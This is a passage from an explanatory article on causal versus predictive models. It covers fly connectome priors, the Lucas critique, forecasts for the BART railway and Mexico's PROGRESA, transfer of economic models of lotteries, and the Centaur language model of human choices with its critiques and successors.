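The prior is necessary because the fly has more than ten billion ordered pairs of neurons, of which only about 0.01% form a synapse. Estimating every pair from scratch would produce billions of small false effects. For a single pair, the combined estimate is roughly

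estimate = (1 − k) · prior guess + k · measured effect

k = prior variance / (prior variance + measurement variance)

Suppose two neurons have no synapse, so the prior guess is zero, with a variance of 0.01. A short experiment measures an effect of 0.3 with a variance of 0.09. The weight on the measurement, k, is then 0.1, and the estimate shrinks to 0.03. If a hundred times as much data still gives 0.3, k rises to 0.92 and the estimate to 0.275. With enough data, the estimate would therefore reflect a real effect that the connectome lacks, such as one carried by a peptide.

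The researchers tested this on a simulated fly brain, stimulating one neuron while recording all the others. They made the true effects differ somewhat from the prior. With the prior, the error was at least ten times smaller for the same amount of data. At the longest recording they tried, the method with the prior explained most of the variance in the true effects, while the method without it still did worse than a constant guess. Both methods would reach the right answer with unlimited data, so in this comparison the wiring only reduced the amount of data needed to estimate the causal effects.

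The simulation favoured the method, because the researchers generated the true effects from the connectome itself. Judging by the worm atlas, effects measured in a real animal could match synapse counts much less closely. Nobody has yet combined the necessary techniques in a fly, including recording the voltage of many identified neurons while stimulating them independently. The researchers suggest starting with small circuits that should dominate the brain's activity. In their analysis of the wiring, about 50 neurons account for most of each of the ten strongest patterns.

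An effectome would also hold only for the state in which it was measured. At many synapses, the effect depends on the gap between the receiving neuron's voltage and the level towards which the synapse pulls it. If that level is 0 millivolts, the same signal has three times as much effect on a neuron at −60 millivolts as on one at −20. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* therefore treats each estimate as valid only for small pushes around one state. Similarly, for the worm, *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that maps averaged over trials cannot explain changes in behaviour within seconds or minutes. The synapses may stay the same while their effects change, so predicting the result of a silencing experiment in a hungry fly from measurements in a fed one would require a model of how hunger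 alters those effects.

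## Predicting human choices in new settings

Hunger can change how a fly's neurons affect one another even though the wiring stays the same. People can also change their behaviour because they notice that the rules have changed. A relation that described their choices well under the old rules may then stop holding, even if it was causal under those rules.

### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique concerns the statistical models that governments used in the 1970s to compare economic policies. The relations in these models summarise decisions that people make partly based on the policy they expect.

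The best-known example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

unemployment := 5 − ½ · (inflation − expected inflation)

because businesses hire more when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as everyone expects inflation of 2%, the records fit the line 6 − ½ · inflation. A government might conclude from this line that permanent inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. But once people expect 6%, unemployment goes back to 5%.

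The fitted line fails here, but the equation behind it still holds. Economists who build structural models hope to find equations like this. They write down people's preferences and the constraints they face, and derive their choices from these. If a new policy changes only the constraints, the model should still work. But the preferences, or other quantities assumed to be fixed, may change too. If businesses review their prices more often when inflation is high, the ½ changes, and the structural equation fails along with the line. An economic or psychological theory is therefore a causal model only with respect to changes that leave its parameters fixed.

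### Forecasting a railway before it opened

One early test of a structural model concerned BART, the rail system San Francisco was building in the early 1970s. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which estimate the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) explains in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that it is very hard to get a useful answer from such a model about a kind of transport that does not yet exist.

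McFadden modelled the choices of individual travellers instead. In the simplest version, each way of getting to work has a value V, which falls with its time and cost, and

share of travellers choosing option i = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. Data on existing trips show how much weight people give to a minute and to a dollar. To add a railway, one works out its V from the timetable and the fares and includes it in the sum. This assumes that people will weigh minutes and dollars on the train as they do on the bus.

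McFadden's team surveyed travellers before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when it was running:

| Journey to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden's was almost exactly right, though he says it was partly "right for the wrong reasons". His team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. It had also overestimated bus use, so its forecast for bus and BART together was 21.2%, when the real figure was 18.4%. The errors of up to four points for the other options are probably a better guide to the model's accuracy than the error of 0.1 for BART.

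The formula can also give wrong predictions because it assumes that a new option draws travellers from each existing option in proportion to its share. Suppose 80% of people drive, 20% take the bus, and a new train has the same V as the bus. The formula then predicts that 67% will drive, 17% will take the bus and 17% will take the train. If people see the train as another bus, the real shares will be 80% for driving and 10% each for bus and train. A model could therefore have the right weights for time and cost and still overestimate bus use, though McFadden does not say that this happened.

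The official forecast was not a strong benchmark either. McFadden describes it as a loose gravity calculation with some "boosterism" added. Forecasts for American railways were often much too high. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* cites a 1989 study of ten federally funded projects in which forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. McFadden's result shows that a structural model could forecast demand for something new, but it does not show how well a careful statistical forecast would have done.

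### A school subsidy in Mexico

A randomised experiment provided a stricter test. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income. For the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages joined the programme and 186 served as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the programme's effects using only data from families that had received no payments.

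These data contained no school subsidies, but the wages that children could earn varied, and a family that sends a child to school gives up that wage. Suppose a child could earn 100 and the subsidy is 30. The family has its other income plus 30 if the child goes to school, or plus 100 if the child works. Without a subsidy, a family with 30 more in other income and a child who could earn 70 faces the same choice. Comparing families that face different wages can therefore show how a subsidy would change attendance. Todd and Wolpin's full model also covers parents' decisions, over many years, about having more children.

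Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects follow the experimental ones closely. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), uses the same test. The close match is strong evidence because the villages were assigned at random and the model had to predict an intervention absent from its data. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to design a different payment schedule, which they predict would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment cannot confirm that prediction because no village received the alternative schedule.

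The method depends on families treating a subsidy like a child's earnings. Todd and Wolpin note that a rival model, by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, lets the two kinds of income have different effects, but estimating the difference requires data from families that already receive the subsidy. Another risk was that control families had already changed their behaviour because they expected to join the programme later. If so, the model should have fitted the 1998 data worse than the 1997 data, which were from before the programme began, but it fitted both years about equally well.

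Neither the railway study nor the school subsidy study compared a causal model with a good purely predictive one. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier studies that did. In the first, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used earlier data to forecast how older workers would respond when a firm offered them a bonus to retire in 1982. A structural model, in which workers weigh up their future income, predicted the departures better than an ordinary regression. In the second, Keane and Wolpin forecast which occupations young men would have later in life. The structural model did better for white-collar jobs and the non-structural one for blue-collar jobs. The structural model had the clearer advantage in the retirement study, where incentives had changed sharply. This is what Lucas's argument would suggest, but two studies are too few to establish a pattern.

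### Putting a price on lotteries

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger comparison. It uses data from experiments in which people stated the certainty equivalent of a lottery, the sure amount they would find equally attractive. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. The data came from 44 subject pools (groups of people) in 14 published papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per pool.

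Two of the models were economic theories. Expected utility theory has a single parameter here, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and also allows people to treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = δ · p^γ / (δ · p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

so that they may, for instance, overweight small chances. The purely predictive rivals were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies on similar lotteries in the training data. Economists call such flexible methods black boxes.

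Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another, using three measures:

- Transfer error is the model's average error in the new pool.
- Normalised transfer error divides this by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new pool itself.
- Transfer deterioration divides it by the same model's error when fitted to the new pool.

Normalising matters because some pools are harder to predict than others. A normalised error of 2 means the transferred model's error is twice the lowest achievable, however noisy the pool is.

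When the training and test answers came from the same pool, the black boxes were slightly better. Each had a lower error than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 pools, and the error of prospect theory was on average 1.06 times that of the random forest. For transfer between pools, the results were:

| Normalised transfer error | Prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.02 | 1.02 |
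| 95th percentile | 2.62 | 6.42 |

The random forest and prospect theory predict equally well when the transfer is easy. When it is hard, the random forest can do several times worse than prospect theory and rarely does much better. Refitting to the new pool also helped the black boxes much more.

### New people or new lotteries

Flexible methods may learn quirks of one pool that do not hold in the next, but Andrews and colleagues found that this cannot fully explain why such methods transfer worse. Thirty of their pools came from a single study in 30 countries, and nearly all of these had valued the same 27 lotteries. Between these pools, the economic models and the black boxes had indistinguishable transfer errors.

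What hurts the black boxes, they argue, is a change in the lotteries. They illustrate this with three imaginary pools:

| Pool | Lottery | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 50% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 20, otherwise 10 | 11 |

A decision tree trained on pool 1 predicts 3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory, with the value of an amount z written as z^a, fits pool 1 when a is about 0.58. Both models predict 3 in pool 2 and are wrong by 1. In pool 3 the tree still predicts 3, while expected utility gives

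(0.1 · 20^a + 0.9 · 10^a)^(1/a)

which is just under 11. The theory has a rule that connects one lottery to another, and the tree does not.

The real data are consistent with this account. Andrews and colleagues used only the lotteries, not people's valuations of them, to predict much of the variation in the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's. In three pools, only the probabilities varied, not the prizes. After training on one of these pools, the random forest's error was typically more than five times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times after training on the other pools.

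The experimenter chooses the lottery, so both kinds of model predict the answer from its cause, as the networks in the visual cortex studies predicted responses from pictures. This result therefore doesn't compare causes with correlations in the usual sense. Economic theory helps by restricting the shape of the function that maps lotteries to answers. The theory gave no clear advantage between countries, where people valued the same lotteries differently and the fitted parameters were wrong for the new pool. Nastl and Hardt's causal predictors of voting and income also had no advantage in new populations.

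The black-box models in this study were also fairly weak. They were trained on one pool at a time and used default settings, because tuning them within a pool made transfer worse. The gap shrank with three training pools. More varied lotteries might narrow it further, as varied recordings seem to have done for the model of mouse visual cortex.

One can also combine theory with machine learning, as Plonsky and colleagues do in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), which reached its published form in 2025. A simple way to do this is to let an algorithm learn only the theory's errors:

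prediction = theory's prediction + learned correction

In the three-pool example, expected utility fits pool 1 perfectly, so the learned correction is zero and the combined model also predicts just under 11 in pool 3. With real data the correction would not be zero, and it could be badly wrong for unfamiliar lotteries. Such a model extrapolates well only if its predictions for those lotteries come mostly from the theory.

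### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and every choice. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and more than 10 million choices in experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other topics.

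They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained only these to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur. It is a purely predictive model, although its inputs include the rules and payoffs of each experiment. This could partly protect it against the Lucas critique, because the training data show how people behave under many different rules.

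The score for each choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better. An average score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, each designed by psychologists for one type of task:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
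| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. The new cover story changed a planning task about spaceships into one about magic carpets. In the new task structure, people chose repeatedly between three sources of reward, whereas the training data had tasks with two options or more than three. Here the cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. Llama did much better than the cognitive model, although it had not been trained on any of the experiments.

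The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but its score may not be good in absolute terms. Such questions normally have five options, and giving each an equal probability produces a score of 1.61. If all the responses were choices among five options, Centaur did no better than that. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six experiments of types absent from the training data, and report that it predicted behaviour well in all of them.

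Centaur's margin over the cognitive models partly reflects how they were compared. Researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but this comparison tested the models on people they had never been fitted to. Centaur receives all of a person's earlier choices as text, so it can adjust to that person as the session goes on.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

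A model can predict the next choice well while capturing little about the task. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice on 90% of trials. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 90% has an average log loss of 0.33, which looks excellent. But it will fail to predict when the person switches after noticing that the other option has become better, and these switches are often what the experiment is designed to study.

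In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore let Centaur run on its own, adding its own choice to the text after each trial instead of a person's. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur had predicted the next choice better than Llama, but it switched less reliably when running on its own, and in some runs it kept making the same choice to the end. The result is less direct because the choices to be predicted in this task came from a simulated learner, not from people.

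In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation and reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures, because a model could explore as much as people do on average without adjusting its exploration to the number of choices left.

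The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. A cognitive model beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them, but it had been fitted to data from this test, which was not among Centaur's training experiments. In the task with three sources of reward, neither model had been fitted to data from the task, and Centaur did much better. A specialised theory may thus be the better model only after it has been fitted to data from the new task.

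### Does Centaur use the instructions?

If Centaur has learned how people respond to rules, changing the rules should change its predictions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted choices much better than the cognitive models. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best:

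| Text given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Everything removed except the earlier choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. But they also report that Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it used some of the information they removed.

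The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems. The people in the data never saw that instruction, and Centaur's input included their earlier choices, in which they pressed other keys. A good predictor of these people should soon start to disregard the instruction. To test whether Centaur can predict the effect of new instructions, researchers would have to give the same instructions to people.

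The test with only the earlier choices is more damaging, because a list of letters with no information about the rewards or the rules was enough to predict choices better than a specialised theory on two tasks. Habits such as repeating or alternating must therefore be quite informative, and the cognitive models seem to make too little use of them. Some of Centaur's margin may come from these habits, which could easily change in an experiment with a different rhythm or layout.

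When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about the critique. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the broader programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur always performs the same task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160 different ones. Both points could be true of a model that predicts people perfectly. They matter for generalisation if the missing mechanisms include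 limits that people have. According to Science (2025), critics have pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people and respond with superhuman speed. A theory that includes limited memory would at least predict that people fail when a list of digits gets longer.

### Successors to Centaur

Researchers have since built several other general models of behaviour. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a version of Centaur that uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. It improved on Centaur even for types of task absent from its training data, but by less than for familiar types, and Centaur's own accuracy was similarly lower for unfamiliar types. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained on data that include 78 social science experiments. Its estimates of experimental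 effects had 82% to 94% less error than those of leading general-purpose language models. Estimating these effects is closer to a causal test than predicting the next choice, because it requires predicting what changes when experimenters alter the conditions. How far the result extends to new settings depends on how much the test experiments differed from those used in training.

Explicit theories have also caught up. The survey in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes cognitive models as short computer programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by people.

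Two of Centaur's developers have moved in the same direction. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from established ideas in psychology. Its central part is a memory that fades and that stores only what it failed to predict. In simplified form,

new memory = retention · old memory + learning rate · (input − prediction from memory)

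CORE is a stack of several such memories. Binz and Schulz trained it on 137 experiments from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. Psych-201 contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). In sessions held out from training, CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur has about 100,000 times as many parameters. CORE also beat a size-matched Transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, in all 62.

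The second comparison is fairer. Centaur was originally trained on the smaller Psych-101, so some of these experiments may have been new to it, while CORE had been trained on all of them. This also means that neither comparison shows that CORE transfers better to new experiments. It is also unclear how much psychological theory contributed to CORE's performance. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors made its score only about 2% worse, and removing forgetting made it 5% worse. Using a single layer made it 38% worse, but ordinary networks also have stacked layers.

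Binz and Schulz also ran CORE on its own, as Namazova and colleagues had done with Centaur, and found that it reproduced 50 of the 67 main findings they checked from the original studies. It did best on exploration, reproducing all 11 findings. It did worst on language and social judgement, with 7 of 12, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. It also failed to reproduce an effect of the kind at issue in the dispute over Centaur. People plan further ahead in a two-step task when the instructions are more intuitive, but CORE did not.
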